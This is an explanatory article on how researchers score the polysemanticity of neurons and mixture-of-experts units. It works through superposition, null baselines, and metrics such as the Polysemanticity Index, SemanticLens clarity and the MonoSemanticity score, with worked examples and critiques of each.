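# Measuring how polysemantic neurons and experts are in neural networks

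## What does it mean for a neuron or an expert to be polysemantic?

A unit in a neural network, such as a neuron or an expert, is polysemantic if it is used for several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it is used for only one. The distinction matters in interpretability research, where researchers study a trained network's internal parts to work out what the network computes. A person can understand a network part by part only if they can name what each part does.

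The best-known polysemantic unit is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They reject the idea that the neuron picks out some subtle property shared by cats and cars. As evidence, they use feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly, which produced images of a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. *Curve Detectors* reports that, for neurons in the same network that respond to curved lines, the method returned curves every time, even with an added term that pushes for varied images. The article concludes that these neurons are not polysemantic in the usual sense, which it gives as "roughly equally preferring different kinds of stimuli". Under that definition, a neuron that responds strongly to one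 kind of stimulus and weakly to another is not polysemantic, but people who count polysemantic neurons disagree a good deal about that case.

Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

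A neuron is one scalar activation inside a layer, recomputed for every input. A concept is a property of inputs that a person can describe, such as an image class or a part of speech. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (a weighted combination of neurons) that represents one property of the input. A model's features need not match the concepts of the person studying it. A reader's comment on the research note *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example. Someone who knows little thermodynamics might see that a direction tracking entropy rises both with heat and when two gases mix, and wrongly conclude that it is polysemantic. According to the note, its author has no good definition of "feature" and knows of none in the literature.

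Even 4e:55 is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, proposed as a working hypothesis that the field had misread its classic cases. On his reading, 4e:55 detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces also excite the neuron, while rounded shapes inhibit it. According to the same article, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

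The share of neurons counted as polysemantic depends heavily on how strictly the term is defined. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The 2023 figure used a stricter and different test. It counted only the 5,203 neurons, out of about 307,000, for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in activation. Better tools probably account for part of the rise, but the neurons cannot have become less polysemantic, because GPT-2 XL's weights did not change between the two counts.

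### Polysemanticity without superposition

Researchers usually explain polysemanticity by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. People observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause.

Take a layer with two neurons and two concepts, A and B. If the feature for A lay along neuron 1 and the feature for B along neuron 2, both neurons would be monosemantic. Now rotate both features by 45 degrees. A's direction becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B's becomes (−0.71, 0.71). When A is present with strength $a$ and B with strength $b$, the activations are

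$$h_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Concept A raises the activation of both neurons, while concept B raises neuron 2's and lowers neuron 1's. The two concepts' directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and projecting the activations onto A's direction returns exactly $a$, whatever the value of $b$. There is no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions, yet neither neuron is monosemantic.

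Some counts treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, called its poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. Counted this way, neuron 1 has two monosemantic poles, one for A and one for B, although the neuron as a whole is polysemantic.

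Adding a third concept creates superposition. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, with an inner product of −0.5 between any two. If A alone is present with strength 1, a projection onto B's direction now returns −0.5 instead of 0. A network can remove that error by setting negative values to zero. But if A and B occur together, each at strength 1, the projection onto A's direction returns 0.5 instead of 1, and setting negative values to zero does not correct this. The arrangement therefore causes little error when concepts rarely occur together and more when they often do. No rotation can make both neurons monosemantic, whereas a 45-degree rotation would have done so in the two-concept case.

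Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, since there are more features than neurons to hold them, but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. According to the research note, training may leave features off the neuron axes even without superposition. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which creates an incentive to align features with the axes, but that incentive may be too weak. The note adds two other ways neurons could be polysemantic without superposition: the features may not be linear, or the network may have memorized codes with no meaningful features in them. Its author has not demonstrated any of this in a real model, and expects superposition to cause a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity that people see.

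The distinction affects how to read the literature, because some authors use "monosemantic" to mean the absence of superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) note that neurons are still polysemantic when features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neuron axes. They explain that by "more monosemantic" they mean only that a model, expert or feature displays less superposition. The rotated pair above would count as fully monosemantic in their usage, so their results about monosemanticity do not by themselves show whether individual neurons are monosemantic.

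### The mixture-of-experts layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token. Every layer adds an update to that vector. In a dense model, part of the update comes from a single feed-forward network, all of whose neurons process every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with $N$ smaller ones, the experts, which sit side by side, and adds a router that determines which of them process a given token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out the computation for a token vector $x$:

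1. The router computes one score per expert from $x$.
2. The layer selects a fixed number $N_A$ of experts, typically those with the highest scores.
3. A function such as the softmax turns the scores into positive weights $g_i$ for the selected experts. All the others get weight zero.
4. Each selected expert computes an output $E_i(x)$, and the layer returns the weighted sum $y = \sum_i g_i E_i(x)$.

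Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer selects the two highest. A softmax over those two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the update is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. The other two experts contribute nothing to this token, though they may well process the next one.

Each expert has its own neurons, which are the entries of its hidden activation vector, $\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x$. Here Swish is a smooth activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The expert then maps $\mathbf{h}$ to its output, $E_i(x) = W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{h}$.

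In a dense mixture of experts, every expert processes every token and the router only sets the weights. A sparse mixture saves computation by skipping most experts. The share of experts that are active, $N_A/N$, is 1 for a dense mixture, 0.25 for the language model Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues call this share "routing sparsity" and Chaudhari and colleagues call it "network sparsity", even though a smaller value means a sparser model.

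### What an expert is sent, computes and writes

A neuron in a dense layer receives every token. For each token, it produces one number and adds that number times a fixed vector (its column of $W_{\text{down}}$) to the layer's output. The input can therefore change only the size and sign of what the neuron adds.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on whether we judge it by the inputs that make it fire or by what it writes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that looks polysemantic only by its inputs. It adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Across the paper's sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. That figure covers what neurons write on one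 occasion, so it is compatible with the older observation that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

An expert is a whole sub-network, and it can be polysemantic at three points:

- In what it is sent. The router may give one expert a mixed bag of tokens, say closing brackets together with French verbs, and give another expert brackets only.
- In what it computes. An expert that receives nothing but brackets may still have some neurons that track nesting depth and others that track the programming language. Each of those neurons could be perfectly monosemantic while the expert as a whole does several things.
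- In what it writes. The output combines all the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$, in proportions that change with the input, so an expert can write in many directions where a neuron has one line.

Measurements at these points can differ, so a score taken at one does not carry over to the others. Herbst and colleagues warn that the router's weight alone does not show that an expert did anything, since a selected expert might output a vector near zero. They argue that adding up the activations of its neurons does not help much, because the sum does not reflect the final output. Their case for treating a whole expert as one interpretable unit therefore requires both that its neurons mostly represent single concepts and that the router sends it a coherent family of tokens.

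### Four kinds of evidence, and the need for a baseline

Researchers can build a score from four kinds of evidence. The first is the inputs that activate a unit. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) breaks a neuron's activations into small components of meaning and clusters those into distinct modes. The second is how few neurons suffice to detect a concept. To measure this, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use only $k$ chosen neurons, to language models. If a probe succeeds with $k = 1$, some neuron tracks the concept by itself.

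When researchers know the features in advance, as in small artificial models, they can read from the weights how much the features overlap. Chaudhari and colleagues do this with feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that one feature gets. Researchers can also ablate the unit, which means removing its contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and see what gets worse. Class-level polysemanticity, a score for experts in image classifiers, is the distance between the losses on each class when an expert is ablated and the pattern in which one class loses everything and the rest lose nothing.

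| Evidence | What researchers record | Sign of polysemanticity | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating inputs | Which inputs make the unit fire | The inputs form unrelated groups | What the unit writes |
| Few units suffice | How well a probe detects a concept from $k$ neurons | The probe needs many neurons | Other concepts that the same neuron serves |
| Shared weights | How far the directions of known features overlap | The directions overlap | Orthogonal features off the neuron axes |
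| Ablation | What gets worse without the unit | Unrelated abilities get worse | Jobs that other units can take over |

None of these scores means much without a null baseline, the score that a unit would get by chance or by a trivial arrangement. For example, researchers often report the probe's success as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. A classifier that ignores the neuron and always answers "yes" scores 0.67 when half the examples contain the concept, and 0.95 when nine in ten do. An F1 of 0.9 is therefore well above the baseline in the first case but below it in the second.

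Overlap between features also has a value expected by chance. Two random unit vectors in a space of $m$ dimensions have an average squared inner product of $1/m$, which is 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.001 in a thousand. A wide layer would therefore show low interference even if its feature directions were random and untrained.

The natural baseline for a neuron's activating inputs is the inputs that activate a random combination of neurons. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision models were no more interpretable than random combinations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) defend neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable units in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and their study includes random-direction baselines.

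When experts are scored by ablation, a trivial arrangement is a bigger danger than chance. For example, a router could send each of ten image classes to its own copy of the same expert. Removing any one copy would make the model fail on one class and leave the other nine unaffected. Each expert would get a perfect score for monosemanticity, although all ten contain the same general-purpose network and only the router tells the classes apart.

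## How is a neuron scored from the inputs that activate it?

Nearly all scores based on activating inputs follow the same procedure. Researchers run a large dataset through the network, keep the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and pass them to a second, pretrained model. That model turns each input into an embedding, a vector whose direction depends on what the input shows, so two photographs of dogs get more similar directions than a photograph of a dog and one of a car. The researchers then measure whether these embeddings form one group or several. They usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for those in opposite directions.

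The second model replaces a person who would look through the pictures for each neuron and decide what they have in common. The score then depends on which inputs that model places close together. If Cammarata is right that neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes, then cat faces and V-shaped flames share one property. But an embedding model trained to match pictures with captions would probably put animals and fire in separate groups, so the neuron would be scored as polysemantic.

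Researchers also have to choose how many inputs to keep and how many groups to allow, and these choices can change the ranking of neurons considerably.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score the channels of a convolutional network. A channel is a neuron that the network applies at every position in an image. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and ran it on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set with 200 classes. For each channel in the network's last two blocks, layer3 and layer4, they:

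1. found the 50 places in the dataset where the channel's activation was highest, and cut out the image patch around each;
2. embedded the patches with CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space;
3. split the embeddings into two, three, four and five clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, and kept the number of clusters with the best separation;
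4. computed three raw scores, $S$, $Q$ and $D$, from the clusters;
5. calibrated each raw score against 20 randomized versions, and multiplied the results.

$S$ measures geometric separation. For each patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette coefficient is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

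A patch at an average distance of 0.2 from its own cluster and 0.8 from the next one scores 0.75. $S$ is the average score over all 50 patches, or zero if that average is negative.

$Q$ measures how well the clusters agree with the class labels of the images that the patches came from. Gupta and Kumar use normalized mutual information,

$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y)+H(l)},$$

where $y$ is the class, $l$ is the cluster, $H$ is entropy and $I$ is the information that one carries about the other. $Q$ is 1 if clusters and classes match exactly and 0 if they are independent.

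$D$ measures whether each cluster has a clear description. Each cluster's average embedding is compared with 1,602 text prompts, made from 200 class names and 67 generic concepts in six phrasings each. $D$ is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters.

They interpret a large $D$ as a sign that the clusters stand for distinct, nameable concepts. The formula supports only "nameable", because it never compares different clusters' best prompts. Two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would score as well as one dog cluster and one car cluster. The six phrasings could also cause a problem. Unless they merged the phrasings before comparing, a cluster's two best matches may be phrasings of the same concept, and the gap would then be small even for a perfectly clear cluster.

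#### Calibration against chance

Raw scores such as $Q$ can be well above zero by chance. Suppose a channel's 50 patches come from 50 different classes and k-means splits them in half. We learn nothing interesting about the classes from these clusters, because no class appears twice. But a patch's class determines its cluster, so $I(y;l)=H(l)=\ln 2$. Since $H(y)=\ln 50$, the raw score is $2(0.69)/(3.91+0.69)=0.30$.

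To correct for this, Gupta and Kumar shuffle the cluster labels 20 times and recompute $Q$ each time. In the example, every shuffle also gives 0.30, so the observed value is exactly what chance produces. In general, they take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ of a raw score $X$ over its randomized versions and compute

$$\hat X = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z=\frac{X-\mu}{\tau},$$

with a tiny constant added to $\tau$ to avoid division by zero. A calibrated score of 0.5 means the raw score is at its chance level, and a score near 1 means it is far above. The index is the product

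$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D.$$

A channel at chance on all three components gets $0.5^3 = 0.125$.

The product of the three components is a weak logical AND, because a component at chance halves the score instead of making it zero. Gupta and Kumar describe it as an AND that gives high scores only to channels with evidence from all three components, but a channel with two components near 1 and the third at chance still scores about 0.5. That is higher than the score of a channel whose three components all lie one standard deviation above chance, which is $0.73^3 = 0.39$.

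The calibration of $S$ has a more serious problem. The paper describes the null as a random rotation of all 50 embeddings together. But rotations preserve distances, as the paper points out, and the silhouette coefficient depends only on distances. The rotated embeddings should therefore have the same $S$ as the originals, apart from small differences due to k-means initialization, and $\hat S$ should be close to 0.5 for every channel. Yet the paper reports that $\hat S$ alone perfectly separates real channels in layer4 from randomized ones. Presumably the experiment used a different randomization from the one described.

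#### Results on ResNet-50

AUROC measures how well each score separates real channels from the null. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomized one, so chance is 0.5.

| Score | layer4 | layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat S$ alone | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| $\hat Q$ alone | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| $\hat D$ alone | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |

(In one place the running text gives 0.599 for the full index in layer4. That looks like a slip, since the authors' table of results gives 0.987 and their introduction about 0.99.)

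A high AUROC shows that a channel's patches have more structure than randomized data, but not that the channel is polysemantic, because patches of a single concept also have structure. For example, channel 1721 in layer4 fires consistently on dog faces, and k-means still finds small subgroups by pose and viewpoint. The index gives this channel a lower score because the subgroups have no distinct descriptions. Channel 1680, whose patches split 54 to 46 between vertical, column-like structures and foliage or textured backgrounds, gets a high score.

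The median layer4 channel scored higher than 75% of layer3 channels, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. I doubt that the index can establish this by itself, since two of its three components are higher for clusters that match class labels or have clear names. The top-scoring channels in layer3 respond to things like fur, stripes and latticework, while those in layer4 respond to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. A layer3 channel that responded to both stripes and latticework could be just as polysemantic as a layer4 channel that responded to both wheels and wings, and still score lower because textures match classes less well.

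#### Swapping patches

An experiment on 10 high-scoring channels from layer4 tested whether the clusters affect the channels' activations. In each image, the patch that activated the channel most was replaced. A new patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range, while a patch from an unrelated channel lowered it. Placing a same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image left the activation at the original site almost unchanged. The differences between the same-cluster swap and the controls were statistically significant (p < 0.05).

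A patch from the channel's other cluster also lowered the activation. Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that the channel is tuned to a specific prototype, but it also casts some doubt on the claim that the channel has two meanings. All the patches came from the channel's 50 strongest activations, so if the channel responded to either columns or foliage, replacing a column with a foliage patch should have kept the activation high. The activation may have dropped because the new patch clashed with the rest of the picture, but the result fits at least as well with a channel that responds to something the two clusters share only in their usual surroundings.

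#### How stable is the ranking?

The number of patches used to compute the index has a large effect on how channels rank. The rank correlation with the 50-patch ranking was about 0.21 when the index was recomputed with 10 patches and only 0.42 with 40. The main text calls the rankings robust to reasonable changes, but a correlation of 0.42 after dropping a fifth of the patches means that many channels change places.

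The choice of text model matters even more. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with another version and recomputing $D$ for 200 neurons gave a rank correlation of only 0.21 between the old and new scores. The paper acknowledges this dependence, as well as the bias from using only the strongest activations, which can miss a concept that activates the channel moderately.

k-means always splits the patches into two to five clusters, so the index can indicate a single group only by showing that the best split is poor. Most high-scoring channels in layer4 ended up with two or three clusters.

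### Clarity and polysemanticity in SemanticLens

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use simpler measures, with no null for comparison. They collect the images that activate a neuron most and crop each one to the part responsible for the activation. They then embed the crops, by default with DINOv2, a model trained on images without text.

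The clarity of a neuron is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its $n$ example images:

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf v_i,\mathbf v_j).$$

For polysemanticity, they divide the examples into two clusters, add up the embeddings in each cluster, and compute one minus the clarity of the two sums. Since two vectors form only one pair, this is

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1-\cos\Big(\sum_{i\in C_1}\mathbf v_i,\ \sum_{i\in C_2}\mathbf v_i\Big).$$

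Suppose a neuron's four example images are two dogs, both with embedding $(1,0)$, and two cars, both with embedding $(0,1)$. Of the six pairs, two have similarity 1 and four have similarity 0, so clarity is $2/6 \approx 0.33$. The clusters sum to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, which are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0 and polysemanticity is $1-0=1$.

If two wolves at $(0.8,0.6)$ replace the cars, their direction is much closer to that of the dogs. Each of the four mixed pairs has a similarity of 0.8, so clarity rises to $(2+3.2)/6=0.87$. The sums are $(2,0)$ and $(1.6,1.2)$, with a cosine of 0.8, so polysemanticity falls to 0.2.

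The table below shows where the two measures differ on larger sets, with 20 example images per neuron. Except in the last row, two images have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 if they are not.

| The neuron's 20 images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two groups of ten | 0.47 | 1 |
| Three groups of seven, seven and six | 0.30 | 1 |
| Nineteen alike and one stray | 0.90 | 1 |
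| Every pair equally similar, at 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.10 (for an even split) |

Two groups of ten images and a uniformly vague set have the same clarity but different polysemanticity scores. However, the polysemanticity score can't distinguish two meanings from three, because the method always makes two clusters. It also ignores the clusters' sizes, so one stray image among twenty can give the same maximum score as an even split between two unrelated concepts. Whether this happens depends on the clustering algorithm.

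A common complaint about such methods is that researchers have to set the number of clusters by hand. Lee, Kwon and colleagues argue in *SPICE* that this limits how widely the methods can be applied, especially to transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

#### Do people agree with the scores?

Dreyer and colleagues recruited over 218 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and ran separate studies for their different measures. To measure polysemanticity, they showed participants the 20 image patches that most activated a neuron and asked whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. The neurons came from the penultimate layers of three image classifiers. "One" counted as 0 (monosemantic), "two" and "three or more" as 1 (polysemantic), and "no common theme" as 0.5.

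Each task also included a control question with a known answer, which showed images either from one very clear neuron or from two such neurons mixed together. The researchers discarded results with less than 72% correct on these questions, which left 85 of 108.

The computed measures correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74. The polysemanticity score matched those judgments more closely than clarity did, and more closely than a rival score based on how much clarity increases after clustering. So splitting the examples before comparing them seems to capture something about how people see these sets. But because "two" and "three or more" both counted as 1, we can't tell from the study whether the score tracks the *number* of meanings. Participants judged the same kind of image set that the score uses, so their agreement supports using the second model in place of a person looking at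 the top images. It doesn't show what the neuron responds to at lower activations.

The model did better than people on a related task, which was to pick the odd one out of three sets of images, two of which came from the same neuron. Participants were right 85.6% of the time, while comparing the model's embeddings gave the right answer in over 97% of cases. Dreyer and colleagues caution that people on the platform often hurry through surveys, so 85.6% isn't the best that people can do.

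#### Clearer neurons are not always less polysemantic

Dreyer and colleagues also used the measures to compare training methods. They trained four networks on a subset of ImageNet, with and without a penalty on the size of the activations in the penultimate layer, and scored each neuron from the 50 images that activated it most.

| Network | Clarity without → with penalty | Polysemanticity without → with penalty |
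|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0% → 60.2% | 91.5% → 67.0% |
| ResNet50 | 47.7% → 56.4% | 89.3% → 87.7% |
| VGG-13 | 41.8% → 52.1% | 83.3% → 83.2% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 35.6% → 48.0% | 84.8% → 71.8% |

The penalty made neurons clearer in all four networks, but it reduced polysemanticity substantially in two of them and hardly at all in the other two. Clarity scores alone would not have shown this difference.

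The polysemanticity averages are high, at around 0.9. By comparison, if every pair among a neuron's 50 images had a similarity of 0.45, an even split would give a score of only about 0.05. The high averages mean that the images usually fall into very different groups or that one or two outliers often form their own cluster, but we can't tell which from the averages alone.

Dreyer and colleagues used different numbers of examples in different experiments. They showed participants 20 patches in the polysemanticity study and computed scores from 50 images in the training experiments. The choice of embedding model also affected how closely the scores matched human judgment. For similarity between neurons, scores from newer CLIP models matched human judgment more closely than those from older ones.

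### The MonoSemanticity score

Any fixed number of top images is somewhat arbitrary, since one neuron may fire on five images in a dataset and another on five thousand. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid the choice by using every image and weighting it by the neuron's activation. They first rescale the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ for the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, the score is

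$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a neuron that is silent on most images could not score near 1. Pach and colleagues report many scores near 1, so they must have used the version above, which also matches their description of the score as a weighted average.

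They used it to compare the neurons of CLIP with the units of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The best neuron in each of five CLIP layers scored 0.01. In autoencoders with as many units as the layer had neurons, the best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86. In those 64 times as wide, the best unit scored 1.00.

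Those scores are for the best units, and the averages are much lower. For one type of autoencoder on CLIP's last layer, the average was 0.16 at the original width, rose to 0.23 at four times that width, and fell to 0.13 at 64 times. The neurons themselves averaged 0.0135.

#### Why ordinary neurons score so low

The rescaling explains a good part of the difference. Most units of a sparse autoencoder are at zero for most images, so those images get no weight. An ordinary neuron in CLIP can take positive and negative values, and an image for which its activation is near average may get a weight around 0.5.

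A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 images, of which ten are identical images of a koala and the other 990 resemble neither the koala nor each other. A sparse unit with a rescaled activation of 1 on the koala images and 0 on everything else scores 1. An ordinary neuron has an activation of 1 on the koala images and 0.5 on everything else. The same ten images activate it most, and the koala pairs still contribute 90 to the numerator, but the denominator is about 255,000, so it scores less than 0.001. Both would score 1 on clarity, which is computed from the top ten images.

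The reported numbers look very much like this. The scores of CLIP's neurons barely differ, with a mean of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0003. The weights are probably spread so evenly that each score is close to the average similarity of any two images in the dataset, since it would be odd for all the neurons to be equally polysemantic. The example neuron that Pach and colleagues show does have mixed top images, from cellphones to rulers, so autoencoder units may well be more monosemantic. But the size of the gap between their scores and those of the neurons depends on how often a unit is silent as well as on what it responds to.

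Some scores depend on very few images. The average similarity between $n$ equally weighted vectors can't be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, because vectors can't all point away from each other. The lowest reported score is −0.14, which is possible only if the unit's weight is concentrated on the equivalent of about eight images or fewer. Some of the perfect scores in very wide autoencoders may also depend on very few images, since a unit that fires on just two near-identical photographs would score 1.00.

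#### The embedding model sets the scale

Pach and colleagues computed the scores with two embedding models. Neurons in CLIP's last layer averaged 0.0135 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP, while the autoencoder units averaged 0.16 and 0.59, respectively. A score of 0.5 would therefore be excellent with DINOv2 but close to the neurons' average with CLIP.

The ordering of neurons is more stable than their score values. Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants the 16 top images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing, collecting three answers for each of 1,000 pairs. The majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was about 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. Scores computed with CLIP embeddings matched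 people's choices about equally well. Both embedding models are therefore useful for ranking neurons mainly when the scores are far apart.

The SemanticLens polysemanticity score also depends on the baseline similarity between images. Suppose a neuron's 20 example images were drawn at random and split into two groups of ten, and every pair had the average similarity that the CLIP neurons' scores suggest. That similarity is 0.0135 with DINOv2, which would give a polysemanticity score of 0.88, and 0.48 with CLIP, which would give 0.10. A neuron with no theme would therefore look extremely polysemantic with one model and nearly monosemantic with the other. The number of examples changes the baseline too. With 50 images, the DINOv2 figure falls to 0.75, because sums over more images average out their differences. The real baselines would be somewhat higher, because a clustering algorithm would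 look for the most different halves. Gupta and Kumar's calibration is meant to supply this kind of comparison, which the SemanticLens and MonoSemanticity scores lack.

The MonoSemanticity score doesn't require choosing a number of clusters. But like clarity, it is an average over pairs, so it can't distinguish a neuron with two sharp meanings from a neuron with one vague meaning. Like every score in this section, it also depends on which images the dataset contains.

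### Neuron embeddings

An older method does not use the second model. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, represents each input with a vector specific to the neuron, called the neuron embedding. A neuron receives a vector $\mathbf h$ from the previous part of the network and has a vector of input weights $\mathbf w$. Its activation is computed by multiplying the two entry by entry, adding up the products and applying an activation function. The neuron embedding is the list of products before the addition, $\mathbf e=\mathbf h\odot\mathbf w$.

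For example, let $\mathbf w=(1,1,0)$, and take two inputs with $\mathbf h_1=(3,0,5)$ and $\mathbf h_2=(0,3,5)$. The neuron's sum is 3 for both. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but only because of the third entry, which has a weight of 0. Their neuron embeddings are $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$, which have a similarity of 0 because the two inputs activate the neuron through different entries.

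Foote applied the method to GPT2-small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL, with 10,000 texts. For each neuron, he kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum known activation. He took the first 100 he found instead of the strongest 100, to capture more of what the neuron does below its peak. He then merged the examples step by step into clusters, up to a distance threshold of 0.5, where distance is one minus cosine similarity. The threshold determines how many clusters form, and there can be just one. He proposed measuring polysemanticity by the number of clusters and by the average and maximum distances between examples.

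The median distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 when clustering on $\mathbf h$ alone. Multiplying by the weights made the clusters tighter and moved them further apart. This comparison is more useful than finding that distances between clusters exceed distances within them, which the threshold of 0.5 more or less guarantees.

The number of examples matters because a small sample can miss a neuron's rarer behaviour. One neuron in GPT2-small had a common behaviour and a rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1. A random draw of 20 strong examples would include the rare behaviour only about a third of the time, and otherwise the neuron would look perfectly monosemantic. With 100 examples, the chance of seeing it rises to about 86%. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports a similar case, found with a method that generates several descriptions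 for each feature of a language model and scores how diverse they are. Feature 3815 in layer 47, which earlier work had given a single description and labelled monosemantic, responded to several distinct concepts.

Foote also tried to train for a better score. He built a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its 64 hidden neurons with an added penalty for distance between the neuron embeddings that activate the same unit. The median of the average distances fell from 0.21 to 0.08. But the share of units active on each input rose from 2.4% to 9.1%, and replacing the hidden activations with the autoencoder's output lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. The typical unit fired on 32 test images instead of 7. Foote suggests that units began to represent broader features and tentatively thinks they became easier to interpret.

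These distances may also shrink because training concentrates a unit's input weights on a few entries. The other entries then contribute little to the product, so all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The unit would score as monosemantic even if people saw several concepts in the images that activate it. A score from a separate embedding model would not have this weakness, since changing the unit's weights does not change the image embeddings.

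## How can such a score be shown to be right or wrong?

Nobody knows in advance how many concepts a neuron in a trained network represents, so researchers can't check a polysemanticity score against the right answer. Instead, they compare scores with each other, recompute them on other data, try them on artificial units whose concepts they chose, and ask people for their judgments. These tests can more easily show that a score is wrong than that it is right.

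### Agreement between measures

Two older measures use the class labels of images. The class selectivity index compares a unit's mean activation on one class, $\mu_A$, with its mean activation on all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}.$$

Researchers compute the score for the class with the highest mean activation. It is 1 if only that class activates the unit and 0 if the two means are equal. To compute precision, they take the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly and find the share that belongs to the most common class. Earlier researchers called units with a precision above 0.75 "object detectors".

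*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) computed the selectivity index and precision of about 5,200 units in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The two measures gave very different results. Of the 2,239 units sampled from layer fc7, 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

The formula explains how so many units can have a high index. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and to nothing else. For any one of those 50, the unit's mean response to the other 999 classes is 49/999, or about 5%, of its mean response to that class. The index is therefore 0.91, even though the unit responds to 50 classes.

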